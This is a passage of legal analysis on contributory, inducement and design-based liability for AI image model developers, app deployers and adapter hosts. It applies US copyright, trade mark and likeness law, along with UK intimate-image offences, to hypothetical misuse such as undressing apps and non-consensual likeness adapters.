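Sotomayor drew her account of aiding and abetting from two recent decisions. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the claimants argued that social media companies had helped the terrorist group ISIS commit an attack. The companies knew that ISIS and its supporters used their platforms, failed to remove many of the accounts, and allegedly recommended the group's posts through their algorithms. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that an aider must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong to help it succeed. It found that the platforms had given ISIS no special treatment and that the connection between their services and the attack was too remote.

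*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned gun manufacturers whose weapons reached Mexican drug cartels. The manufacturers surely knew that some dealers sold guns unlawfully, but they sold to independent distributors, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew, or could find out, which dealers supplied the cartels. Most successful claims identify a particular crime that the defendant helped to commit. Because Mexico accused a whole industry of assisting unidentified dealers, it had to allege "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", which it failed to do.

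Sotomayor thought Cox was in much the same position as the gun manufacturers. MarkMonitor's notices identified internet connections but not the people using them. After three notices about one house, Cox could be practically certain that someone would infringe there again, but it could not know whether that would be a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own, which made its position even more like the manufacturers'.

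A developer that sells access to its model through apps is also one step removed from users. If developer A supplies its model to B, which runs an ordinary photo editor, A's general knowledge that some of B's customers will make sexual images would probably not make A an aider. The case against A is stronger if A learns that B's app exists to undress people in images without their consent and keeps supplying it. A then knows which business is involved and what it does, so a court could more easily infer that A meant to help.

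The classmate's claim may depend on state law, and state courts do not have to follow these two decisions when they apply their own law of civil wrongs. Many look to the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of US common law, under which someone is liable if they know that another person's conduct is wrongful and give substantial assistance or encouragement. Under that rule, a complaint that identified D could carry more weight than it would in copyright law after *Cox*.

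### Trade marks

Knowledge matters more in trade mark law. In *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), some pharmacists had sold generic drugs under a competitor's brand name, and the competitor sued the makers of the generics. The Supreme Court said that a manufacturer is liable if it intentionally induces trade mark infringement or continues to supply its product to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Lower courts have extended the rule to some services. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the Second Circuit held that an online marketplace was not liable just because it knew in general that counterfeits were sold on its site. Liability required knowledge of particular listings.

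Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* describes the trade mark rule as older and potentially broader than the rules the Court now applies to copyright and patents. But in *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Court called the trade mark rule, known as the *Inwood* standard, narrow.

Suppose D uses B's app to put the cartoon character and the studio's logo on T-shirts and sells them. The studio sends B the account name and links to the shirts, but B keeps serving D. B may be liable under *Inwood* for helping D to infringe the trade mark, yet, oddly, the same notice and inaction do not make B a contributory infringer of the copyright in the drawing under *Cox*.

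### After *Cox*

The effects came quickly. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) reports that on 6 April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a $46.7 million verdict against another internet provider. OpenAI then asked Judge Stein to reject the claim he had allowed a year earlier. On 25 June, in *The Times’s Response to OpenAI’s Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), the New York Times dropped its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to users' infringement. It asked permission to claim instead that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's own infringement in training and supplied services tailored to that infringement.

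On 6 August Judge Stein dismissed the claim about users with prejudice and refused to allow the new theories, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*. He did not decide whether the theories were sound. In passages that Microsoft (2026) quotes in a later brief, he reasoned that the newspapers could have relied on inducement and tailored services from the start, because both theories were available before *Cox*. Adding them now would have meant reopening evidence-gathering about Microsoft's intent.

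The Times and a group of regional newspapers then dropped their remaining contributory claims against Microsoft. Book authors suing the same companies refused to drop their claim, which also concerns training, and on 4 September Microsoft asked the court to dismiss it. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

The court also dismissed Ziff Davis's contributory claim, but it dismissed the part about newer models such as GPT-5 without prejudice, so Ziff Davis could in principle bring that part again. The news publishers suing Cohere dropped their contributory claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims*. A music publishers' suit against the social network X over its users' posts ended in July, according to Mealey's *X, Music Publishers Dismiss Induced Infringement Claims In Wake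 Of Cox* (2026).

Claims survive more easily when they don't depend on knowledge alone. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that in May a California judge allowed authors to proceed against the chip company NVIDIA over scripts that allegedly served only to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are opposing the image generator Midjourney's attempt to use *Cox* against them, arguing that the decision still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement.

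Six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California let a contributory claim proceed under the old test on little more than notice and inaction. The photographer Michael Grecco alleged that Twitter had ignored his requests to remove 111 pictures. In a footnote, the court distinguished *Cox* on the grounds that Twitter had received notice and done nothing, and that Grecco had alleged wilful infringement. Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, finds this unconvincing and suspects that the judge had drafted most of the opinion before *Cox* came out. Cox had also received notices, and the jury had found its conduct wilful. A better distinction, which the court did not clearly draw, is that Twitter stored the pictures and could delete them individually, whereas Cox could only cut off a whole connection. Cotropia and Gibson consider the position of such hosts unsettled.

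### Whether *Cox* fits AI

Cox, an internet provider, knew which account used which connection, but not who was online, and it could not directly control what users did. A closed model's developer can log every prompt and output, link them to an account, and refuse the next request without cutting off a whole household's internet access. Jones Day expects claimants to contrast AI developers with passive internet providers.

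The contrast may not help them much. Thomas described Cox's limited knowledge when he set out the facts, but his rule does not depend on it. If knowing about infringement and doing nothing is not enough for liability, knowing more and doing nothing should not be enough either. Suppose the cartoon studio sends A the account number behind twenty infringing prompts. A checks its logs, confirms the complaint and does nothing. Under the majority's rule, A is not a contributory infringer unless it encouraged the prompts or its model has no significant lawful use. Under Sotomayor's approach, the studio would have a much better case, because A knows which account is responsible, what its user is making and that the user is likely to make more.

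A claimant could try to read *Cox* narrowly, since Thomas introduced it as a case about merely providing a service to the general public, and a company whose model draws the character arguably does more. Judge Stein had reasoned similarly in April 2025, when he compared OpenAI to the film-maker in *Kalem*, who supplied the infringing work itself rather than just the means of copying. But the Court in *Cox* treated *Kalem* as a case about advertising an infringing use, which weakens the comparison. The claimant now seems better off using the model's contribution to the picture to argue that the company itself made the copy.

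The contrast with internet providers also disappears for open-weight models. Once a user runs the model at home, the developer sees less of what the user does than the internet provider Cox saw of its subscribers' activity, and it has no account to close. A platform that hosts adapters is somewhere in between.

Keeping a complete log of requests does not amount to knowing about misuse. No one can read every prompt sent to a popular model, and an automated filter may flag D's request without any employee seeing it. Actual knowledge normally requires a person to be aware of the relevant facts, so an unread flag probably amounts to constructive knowledge at most. Even an employee who reads the request may be unable to tell that it is wrongful.

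### Whether knowledge rules reward not looking

If liability begins when a company learns of a specific wrong, the company has a reason not to learn of it. It can keep no logs, employ few moderators and avoid investigating suspicious accounts. A more careful competitor creates evidence that can be used against it. For example, the music publishers relied on Anthropic's work on guardrails in their first suit against the company.

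Courts can counter this with constructive knowledge, which makes a company answerable for what a reasonable business would have found. A judge must then decide how much checking is reasonable, which starts to resemble a negligence inquiry. The standard can also pressure companies to read private conversations. Wilful blindness is narrower and covers a manager who has incriminating logs deleted, but probably not a company that, for privacy reasons, decided from the start not to store prompts.

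Under *Cox*, by contrast, a company that investigates no longer becomes a contributory infringer because of what it finds. It therefore has less reason to avoid looking, but also less reason to act on what it finds. Sotomayor complained that internet providers could now ignore infringement without liability. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, correctly objects that the Court did not tell them to ignore it, but this does not answer Sotomayor's complaint.

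Some evidence already suggests that the incentives have changed. Textbook publishers suing Google over advertisements for counterfeit books wanted to see takedown notices that other people had sent it. Google dropped its safe-harbour defence after *Cox*, and a judge held that the publishers' request no longer mattered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026). Google evidently thought it could defend itself without proving that it had handled complaints properly. One litigation choice does not show that companies have stopped handling complaints, and the risk of direct liability, trade mark claims and bad publicity gives them other reasons to continue.

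A rule based on complaints avoids much of the difficulty, because a company that refuses to look at its logs can still be told about misuse. The rule works better for the studio, which can pay a firm to search for copies, than for the classmate. She may not learn about the picture until other students have seen it, and she may never find out which app D used.

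## Products made for wrongdoing

A company can also be liable because of what it supplies, even if it never learns who misuses it. Generally, a maker is liable for a product that is useful only for wrongdoing, but not for one with substantial lawful uses. For example, a locksmith may sell blank keys to anyone, but may not sell a customer a copy of a stranger's front-door key. In copyright law, *Cox v. Sony* left two routes to liability open, and this is the second, which applies to a service "tailored to infringement".

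The rule lets courts infer a seller's intent from the product. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court explained that the public has no legitimate interest in a product that is good for nothing but infringement, so it is fair to presume that the seller wants buyers to infringe. Selling a product that has other uses is much weaker evidence of that intent.

### *Sony v. Universal*

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They sought damages and a ban on its sale, but nothing from the people who used it. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a five-to-four majority in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Each side had surveyed several hundred owners in 1978, and both surveys showed that most used the machine mainly for time-shifting, which means recording a programme to watch once later and then erasing it. Many also kept libraries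 of tapes. Sony had no contact with owners after the sale, so the studios had to argue that it was liable for selling a machine it should have known some buyers would use to copy illegally.

No copyright precedent supported liability on that basis alone, so Stevens turned to patent law. Section 271(c) of Title 35 of the US Code makes a seller liable for knowingly supplying a component especially made to infringe a patent. It exempts any "staple article", meaning an ordinary product suitable for substantial non-infringing use. Without the exemption, someone who patented a lamp could control the sale of the ordinary screws that hold it together. Stevens saw a similar danger in letting film studios control the sale of video recorders. He held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

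The Betamax passed this test for two reasons. First, some copyright owners did not mind people recording their programmes. Representatives of the major sports leagues and Fred Rogers, who made a popular children's programme, said so at trial, and an educational station in Los Angeles allowed at least some home taping of 62 of its 107 programmes. Second, the Court held that time-shifting at home was fair use even without the owner's permission.

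Stevens did not say how much recording was authorised. The usual figure of roughly 9 percent comes from *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005), where Justice Stephen Breyer took it from a survey the studios had prepared. It covers religious, educational and sports programmes whose owners had testified that they did not object. Much of the other 91 percent was time-shifting, so not all of it was unlawful. Breyer nevertheless read *Sony v. Universal* to mean that the authorised share was enough by itself, which would make the test very easy to pass.

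Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting with three other members of the U.S. Supreme Court, proposed a stricter test based on what buyers actually do. A maker would not be liable if a significant portion of the use was lawful, but could be if virtually all of it infringed copyright. The trial court had made no finding on those proportions, so Blackmun wanted to send the case back. He also thought the majority had confused liability with remedy, since a court could hold Sony liable and order it to pay a royalty without stopping the sale of video recorders.

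### Whether copyright should have borrowed the rule

In *Unwinding Sony*, the copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer argue that the borrowing was a mistake. They object that the Court hardly looked at the text or history of the Copyright Act, which Congress had just rewritten. The new Act contained many express exemptions, but none for staple articles, and Congress had expected judges to keep developing the rules on infringement case by case. Patent law also has a different purpose, which is to promote technological innovation, so a rule that protects technology companies fits there more naturally than in a law meant to reward authors.

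Law professors and USACM, the US policy committee of a society of computer scientists, took the opposite view in a brief in *Grokster*, arguing that the limit was as sound for copyright as for patents. They seem to be right that some limit is needed. Even Blackmun accepted that makers of typewriters and cameras should not be liable for every infringing copy. But the need for a limit supports his test as much as the majority's, and Menell and Nimmer's history is a good reason to doubt that Congress wanted the majority's test, which is more generous to manufacturers.

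Menell and Nimmer, in *Legal Realism in Action*, also argue that the protection was always weaker than its reputation, because courts kept applying general principles of tort law. Since *Cox*, courts have much less freedom to do that. The test that used to limit contributory liability is now one of only two ways to establish it, so it matters a great deal how strictly courts apply that test.

### What counts as the product

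Sony sold a single machine, but an AI product has several layers, and a court can reach opposite results depending on whether it looks at a wider or a narrower one. In the table below, "passes" means that the item has substantial lawful uses, so supplying it is not enough to make the supplier liable.

| What the business supplies | Wider unit | Narrower unit |
|---|---|---|
| General image model | The whole model passes | Its ability to draw one protected character may fail |
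| The same model with safeguards removed | The altered model passes | The alteration may fail, depending on the safeguard |
| Adapter of one named person | The adapter and base model together pass | The adapter alone may fail |
| App sold as an undressing tool | The model underneath passes | The app fails |
| "Undress" button in a photo app | The photo app passes | The button fails |

The general model is the easiest case because it has lawful uses such as drawing landscapes, logos and birthday cards. Developer A is safe even if thousands of users misuse it, since the test measures the share of lawful uses rather than the amount of harm. A model that makes ten million pictures a day, 1 percent of them unlawful, contributes to 100,000 wrongs a day and still passes. An adapter that people have used for 100 pictures, 95 of them unlawful, probably fails.

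An image model can still make landscapes and other lawful images after its safeguards are removed. It may even have more lawful uses, because a filter that blocks all nudity also blocks life drawing and medical illustration. A claimant would do better to focus on the alteration itself than on the model as a whole. Removing a general nudity filter allows those additional lawful uses, but removing only the block on sexual images of real people allows few, mainly images made with the subject's consent.

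With an adapter, the answer also depends on what the law treats as the wrong. Suppose an adapter draws the classmate, and most users make sexual images with it but some make ordinary portraits. If the wrong is making a sexual image without consent, the portraits are lawful uses and the adapter might pass. If the wrong is using her likeness without permission, the portraits are wrongful too and almost nothing lawful is left. An adapter for the cartoon character raises the second problem, because copyright also covers innocent pictures of the character. Its maker would have to rely on parody, other fair uses or work for the studio.

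An undressing app could have some lawful users, such as adults who upload pictures of themselves, but they are unlikely to account for much of the demand. The app may run on the same model as a respectable photo editor, so one picture can come from an app that fails the test and a model that passes it. This divides responsibility sensibly between deployer B, who built an app for one purpose, and A, who did not. It would be less convincing if A had set up the model specially for B.

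An undressing button inside a larger app is harder to classify. If only the app as a whole is judged, the seller of an undressing tool can escape liability by adding a cropping tool and a few colour filters. If every part is judged separately, hardly any product passes, because a claimant can always describe some part narrowly enough that it seems made for wrongdoing. A general model's ability to draw Disney's Elsa, for example, would count as a product in itself.

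Patent law offers a middle course between these results. Section 271(c) concerns components, and in *Ricoh v. Quanta Computer* (2008) the federal appeals court for patent cases held that a seller cannot escape liability merely by putting an infringing component into a larger product with other, separable features. Applied to AI, that approach would single out any function that a business designed and offered separately and could remove without damaging the rest of the product. The undress button qualifies, and so does an adapter, which is a separate file. The model's ability to draw Elsa's face does not qualify, because it is spread through the weights along with everything else the model learned.

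This seems the best reading, partly because it addresses Stevens's main concern. He feared that liability would let copyright owners control useful machines, but a company can delete an undress button and keep selling the photo editor. Breyer warned in *Grokster* that judges are badly placed to decide what engineers could have built differently. That matters less when the company has already built the function as a separate part. Still, *Ricoh* is a patent case, and copyright courts do not have to follow it.

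### Statutes with a design test

Legislatures have written similar tests into laws on likenesses and sexual images. Byte Back (2026) counts eight US states with laws specifically on AI-generated replicas of a person's voice or likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, also covers the tools that make them. The enacted text, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee 2023 HB2091 Chaptered*, makes a supplier liable if a tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce the likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual" and the supplier knows that the individual has not authorised anyone to make the likeness available.

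The Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee 2023 HB2091 Draft* covered tools for producing "an individual's" likeness without permission. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, quoted that wording and concluded that the provision was aimed directly at those behind AI models and platforms that let users create audio tracks. The enacted version refers to a particular individual, so it fits a voice clone of one singer much better than a program that can imitate anyone.

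The proposed federal NO FAKES Act has the same focus on particular people. It would create a right in one's own voice and visual likeness. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would make a supplier liable for a product that meets any one of three tests:

- It is "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas of a "specifically identified individual".
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from producing them.
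- The supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it as a product for producing them.

These tests closely follow a 1998 US law on tools for breaking copy protection. Suppliers who do not run an online service would be liable only if they also knew, or wilfully avoided knowing, that the product was of this kind. The bill would protect the suppliers of all other products from liability under the Act for replicas that users make and publish. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December.

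Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, liability depends on the maker's intent rather than on the product. The Act forbids anyone to build or supply an AI system with the "sole intent" of creating or spreading child abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, so the classmate could not sue under it even if B broke it.

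The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* uses criminal law and a broader test. Section 72 makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, which is wide enough to cover an adapter or a single function of an app. Creating abuse images need not be its main or only use, but someone must have made or adapted it for that use. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, one target is models optimised to produce such material. The offence was still not in force in late August 2026.

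Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act, in force since 29 June 2026, creates a companion offence for tools that make fake intimate images of adults. It covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a thing "for use as a generator" of such images. A court decides whether the thing was for that use by asking what a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the subject's consent, so a seller cannot rely only on a claim that the tool is for consenting adults. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on the offence.

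### One adapter under each wording

Suppose an uploader trains an adapter on photographs of the classmate without asking her. He posts it on platform C under her name, describes it as "for realistic portraits" and shows only clothed examples. D downloads it and makes a sexual image of her.

Under the ELVIS Act, the uploader is probably liable, because the file's main function is to produce the likeness of one identifiable person and he knows that she did not agree. However, the Act's knowledge requirement concerns distribution of the likeness, not the tool, so he might argue that he never expected anyone to publish the pictures. NO FAKES would probably also cover him, since he designed the file to produce realistic replicas of a specific person without her permission, and neither test requires the content to be sexual.

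The Texas wording probably does not cover him. If he also wanted portraits, sexual images were not his sole intent, and if he says he wanted them and no one can disprove it, sole intent cannot be proved. He could also argue that an adapter is not an "AI system", because it does nothing without a base model.

The UK offence on child abuse images does not apply, because the classmate is an adult. If she were a child, prosecutors would have to show that the uploader made or adapted the file for creating abuse images, and D's misuse of it would not prove that by itself. Under the companion offence for adults, a court would consider how a reasonable person would see the circumstances. The label and the clothed examples help the uploader. If he had posted the file in a forum for sexual deepfakes, or trained it to work best with a pornographic model, a court could disregard the label.

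Most of these results are reversed if B supplies an undressing app that works on a photograph of anyone.

| Wording | Adapter of the classmate | Undressing app for any photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee: "primary purpose or function" | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| NO FAKES bill: "primarily designed" and two alternatives | Probably covered | Probably not covered, unless B designs or markets it for named people |
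| Texas: "sole intent" | Probably not covered | Covered only if B had no other purpose |
| UK, child abuse images: "make or adapt" | Not covered, because she is an adult | Not covered, unless someone made or adapted it for images of children |
| UK, intimate images of adults: "for use as a generator" | Depends on the circumstances | Covered, unless B took all reasonable steps |

B's app is not about any particular person when B releases it. The classmate could argue that it becomes a tool for producing her likeness once D uploads her photograph, but both American likeness tests look at the product as the supplier distributes it, before D makes that choice. Oddly, then, a fan's harmless adapter of one actor may be unlawful while an app that can undress anybody is not. That makes sense in laws that grew out of singers' and actors' worries about imitation, but such laws are a poor substitute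 for a law on sexual images. The UK's adult offence fits the classmate's problem much better because it identifies the tool by the kind of image it is for.

### Token lawful uses

Every version of the test gives a supplier a reason to add a lawful use for show. B could rename the undressing app a "swimwear preview", add a notice telling users to upload only their own photographs, and change nothing else. Blackmun wrote in 1984 that only "the most unimaginative manufacturer" would fail to show that a copying product was capable of some substantial lawful use. Texas's wording is the most vulnerable, because a system with even one genuine secondary purpose falls outside it.

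Breyer answered that a product is "capable" of lawful use only if that use is plausible rather than merely theoretical. On his reading, *Sony v. Universal* does not protect television descramblers just because someone could in theory use one lawfully. He also noted that the defendant in *Aimster* (2003) had failed to show that anyone ever used its file-sharing service lawfully. Under this approach, B would have to show that people want swimwear previews or are likely to want them.

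How much lawful use a product needs to protect its maker from liability remains open. In *Grokster*, the copyright owners' expert found that 75 percent of the files available on the service infringed and another 15 percent probably did. Breyer thought the remaining 10 percent was sufficient because it was close to the authorised share in *Sony v. Universal* and likely to grow, although he conceded that 10 percent "fixed for all time" might be too little. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dismissed much of the evidence of lawful use as anecdotal. Each had the support of two other justices, and the Court as a whole declined to set a figure.

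Courts can also consider marketing. *Grokster* held that *Sony v. Universal* stops courts only from inferring intent from a product's design and distribution alone. If B calls the app a swimwear preview on its website but advertises it elsewhere with before-and-after pictures of undressed women, a court can consider the advertisements. NO FAKES makes marketing a separate test, and the UK's reference to all the circumstances allows the same evidence.

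B's logs would provide evidence of actual use by showing what people upload to the app, but no one has such logs for an adapter that people run at home. A court would have to rely on the adapter's sample pictures, tags and comments, though the figures from Civitai suggest that uploaders learn to avoid the label "nude".

Breyer also objected more generally to close scrutiny of how a product is used. Inventors would have to produce business plans and forecasts in court without knowing how much evidence a judge would want, and a wrong guess could bring heavy statutory damages. This is a serious concern for a small company with a new general-purpose model if its first users happen to be the ones who misuse it most. It is much less serious for B, who chose to build a tool for undressing people and can easily predict how customers will use it.

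## Encouraging misuse: the file-sharing cases

The supplier of a product with many lawful uses can be liable for urging customers to misuse it. This is called inducement. It is the other route to contributory copyright liability that *Cox v. Sony* left open, and the more promising one for claimants in a case about a general AI model. The leading decisions concern software for sharing music and films.

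### From Napster to Grokster

Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs never passed through Napster's servers, but the servers kept an index of who had which file, and every search went through it. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the Ninth Circuit held that the company was probably liable for its users' infringement. Record companies had told Napster about particular files, and Napster could use the index to find those files and block the users who offered them. Napster closed its free service that summer.

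Aimster encrypted the files its users exchanged, then argued that it could not know what they were copying. In 2003 the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, treated this as wilful blindness, and therefore as knowledge. Aimster's tutorial also showed users how to share files using only copyrighted music as examples, and its paid service, Club Aimster, let users download the 40 most popular songs with one click.

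Grokster and StreamCast had no central index. Grokster's software chose some users' computers as "supernodes", which indexed the files on nearby computers and received the searches. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, mostly passed searches directly from one user to the next. Neither company ran a server that handled the searches or the files. Each service's design lacked a feature that had helped make an earlier defendant liable, although the services overlapped in time and their designers were not always reacting to the latest judgment.

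A trial court and then the Ninth Circuit held that Grokster and StreamCast were not liable, because they did not know of specific infringements at a time when they could act on them. According to the Congressional Research Service, no court had previously shielded file-sharing companies in a music piracy case. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in a similar technical position.

### What the Supreme Court decided

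People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the two programs, and the companies conceded that most of the copying done with them was infringing. This proved that the companies knew about the infringement, but in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them because of what they had said and done rather than because they knew.

Justice David Souter's opinion, reproduced by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, makes a company liable if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The claimant must prove that purpose through the company's clear statements or other active steps, and show that people who received the device did infringe. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough for liability, and neither are ordinary business activities such as technical support and product updates.

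Souter stressed three kinds of evidence. The first was that both companies had courted former Napster users, who were known to want infringing copies. StreamCast gave away a program that worked with Napster's network in order to advertise Morpheus to its users. A StreamCast executive wrote that the company would be ready "to capture the flood of their 32 million users" when Napster closed. One draft advertisement said that Napster would soon charge a fee, if the courts did not shut it down first, and asked readers how they would get around that. Nobody could show that StreamCast had published the draft, but the Court thought it revealed the company's purpose whether or not it was published. The evidence against Grokster was thinner. It had put hidden codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it, and had sent out a newsletter promoting its access to popular copyrighted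 music. Both companies also helped users who wrote in with questions about playing copyrighted films.

The Court also noted that neither company had tried to build a filter. StreamCast had rejected another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and had blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network. The software was free and the companies made their money from advertising, so their revenue rose with use, and most use was infringing.

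These kinds of evidence do not carry equal weight. In footnote 12, the Court said that failing to take steps against infringement cannot by itself make a supplier liable if the product has substantial lawful uses. It said much the same about profiting from heavy use through advertising. Both can strengthen other evidence of intent but cannot replace it. This limit is important for AI because most paid image services earn more when people use them more, and no filter catches every protected character. Without footnote 12, a rule against encouraging infringement would in effect require suppliers to install filters.

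Once a claimant has proved the unlawful purpose, however, liability is broad. According to another footnote, the wrongful act includes distributing the tool as well as sending the message, so the studios did not have to prove that each infringing download was made by someone who had read an advertisement.

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts. Grokster closed and agreed to pay $50 million in November 2005. StreamCast continued to contest the case, and a trial court held it liable the following year.

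### LimeWire and isoHunt

Later defendants were more careful about what they said, with limited success. Before people could download the file-sharing program LimeWire, its distributor, Lime Group, asked them to confirm that they would not use it to infringe copyright. The company had also built a filter, but users had to switch it on. In *Arista Records v. Lime Group* (2010), a federal judge in New York held the company liable for inducement without a trial. The company had advertised to people searching for Napster, helped users with infringing downloads and depended on infringement for its income. It had also used filtering to try to stop people sharing songs bought from its own online shop, which the judge treated as a sign that it had chosen not to protect anyone else's music. Lime Group settled for $105 million in 2011.

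In *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013), the Ninth Circuit applied the rule to websites. Gary Fung ran isoHunt and other sites that collected torrents, small files that a computer uses to find the pieces of a larger one. He did not supply the file-sharing software or store any films, but the court held that people can induce infringement through a service as well as a device. One of his sites had a "Box Office Movies" page that invited users to upload torrents for the highest-grossing films then in American cinemas. Fung had also personally helped users find and play pirated films.

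The court also said that a service is not liable for infringements before it formed the unlawful purpose, and that a company that once encouraged infringement can reform by actively discouraging it. This should matter for AI companies, which replace their models and rewrite their marketing every few months. A start-up that launched with pictures of Elsa on its home page is not permanently liable for what its customers make, although quietly removing the pictures may not count as active discouragement.

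### What *Hikma* adds

The Supreme Court returned to inducement on 4 June 2026, in a patent case about a heart drug. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for "Skinny Label" Generic Drugs* (2026), Amarin sold Vascepa for two uses. One was treating very high levels of a blood fat, which was no longer covered by a valid patent. The other was reducing heart risk in patients already taking statins, which was still patented. Hikma sold a cheaper generic version with a "skinny label" that listed only the unpatented use, but doctors could still prescribe it for the patented one.

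Amarin argued that Hikma was encouraging doctors to prescribe its generic for the patented use. Hikma's label did not warn against that use, a leaflet mentioned side effects in people with heart disease, and press releases called the product the "generic equivalent" of Vascepa and quoted Vascepa's sales for both uses. An appeals court thought a doctor could read these together as encouragement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Jackson wrote that courts must look at what the defendant did and intended, rather than only at how others might understand it. Truthful descriptions in line with industry practice, vague statements and a failure to warn did not amount to inducement.

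*Hikma* interprets the Patent Act, but its reasoning probably extends to copyright, since *Grokster* took the inducement rule partly from patent law. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *Supreme Court Reinforces Inducement Pleading Standard*, treats the decision as setting the standard for complaints in both fields. Tushnet's notes on an August 2026 conference, *IPSC Breakout Session 1 Copyright Secondary Liability*, record that the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson also expects *Hikma* to keep inducement liability from expanding. She thinks *Cox* will lead claimants to press on other doctrines, such as vicarious liability, but probably not on inducement.

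AI companies should not take too much comfort from the Hikma case. They choose every example and slogan themselves, while Hikma had little choice about its label's wording because the law required it to match Amarin's except for the patented use. Sellers of generic drugs also have an innocent reason to call them equivalent to the original, since a generic must be equivalent. An AI company would find it harder to give an innocent reason for advertising an image app with an unlicensed picture of Disney's Elsa.

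### A checklist for AI

Lawyers have begun to base advice on these cases. Robinson+Cole's *Copy That* warns that marketing copy, tutorials, example prompts and default workflows can read like a guide to infringement. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) adds design choices and internal messages to the list. The table below applies *Grokster* and *Hikma* to the kinds of evidence an AI business is likely to leave behind.

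| Evidence | Supports inducement | Adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | "Put your child in a scene with Elsa" | "Draw anything you can imagine" |
| Example prompts | A template that asks for a named character | An example that asks for a castle in the snow |
| Gallery | Staff pick pictures of protected characters to attract subscribers | Users' pictures appear automatically, in order of date |
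| Internal messages | A plan to win over users whom a rival's copyright filter has frustrated | An engineer's report that the model can draw Elsa |
| Choice of filters | The company switches off a working copyright filter because customers complain | The company has not built a copyright filter |
| Pricing | An extra charge for a pack of film characters | A charge for computing time |

The plan to attract a rival's frustrated users is the closest match to *Grokster*. When one image service starts refusing requests for film characters, some of its customers will look for another, just as Napster's users did. A competitor that tries to attract them by promising "no copyright blocks" appeals to a known demand for infringement. The word "uncensored" is more ambiguous, because people also want to avoid filters that block medical drawings or political satire.

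The engineer's report shows only that the company knows what its model can do, which does not help the studio much after *Cox*. Evidence about filters and prices generally needs support from the other rows. An advertisement must also encourage something unlawful. Offering portraits "in the style of" a living painter is not necessarily an invitation to infringe, because copyright does not protect style as such.

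### Deployer, developer and host

Inducement usually fits the company behind an app wrapper best. Deployer B, which passes requests to developer A's model, contributes little to the product except its name, advertisements, templates, buttons and price, which are evidence of what a business wants customers to do. Anyone can go to A for a general image model, so B has to offer something more specific, which gives it a commercial reason to promote particular uses.

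Suppose B sells personalised birthday cards and has a button marked "Snow queen". When student D presses it, B's software adds "Elsa from Frozen" to the request before sending it to A. B has written the infringing part of the prompt, which is stronger evidence of encouragement than any slogan and might even make B a direct infringer. If the button adds only "a queen in an ice palace" and Elsa appears anyway, B has not encouraged anyone to copy her.

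B's messages do not automatically count against A. General instructions for connecting to A's model resemble the technical support that *Grokster* excused, even if B later uses the connection badly. Inducement reaches A in a few situations:

- A sells its own app, and is therefore also the deployer.
- A launches the model with sample pictures or prompts that feature protected characters.
- A helps with B's campaign, for example by writing the "Snow queen" template or paying for advertisements that show Elsa.
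- A's internal plans show that it released the model in order to attract people who wanted to infringe.

The last of these could be serious for an open-weight developer. *Grokster* treats distributing the tool as part of the wrong, so A could be liable for infringements by people who downloaded the weights and never saw any promotion. A licence that forbids unlawful use would help to show that A had a different purpose, but LimeWire was held liable even though its users had made a similar promise. Without evidence that the developer meant to encourage infringement, releasing a capable model with weak safeguards is not inducement.

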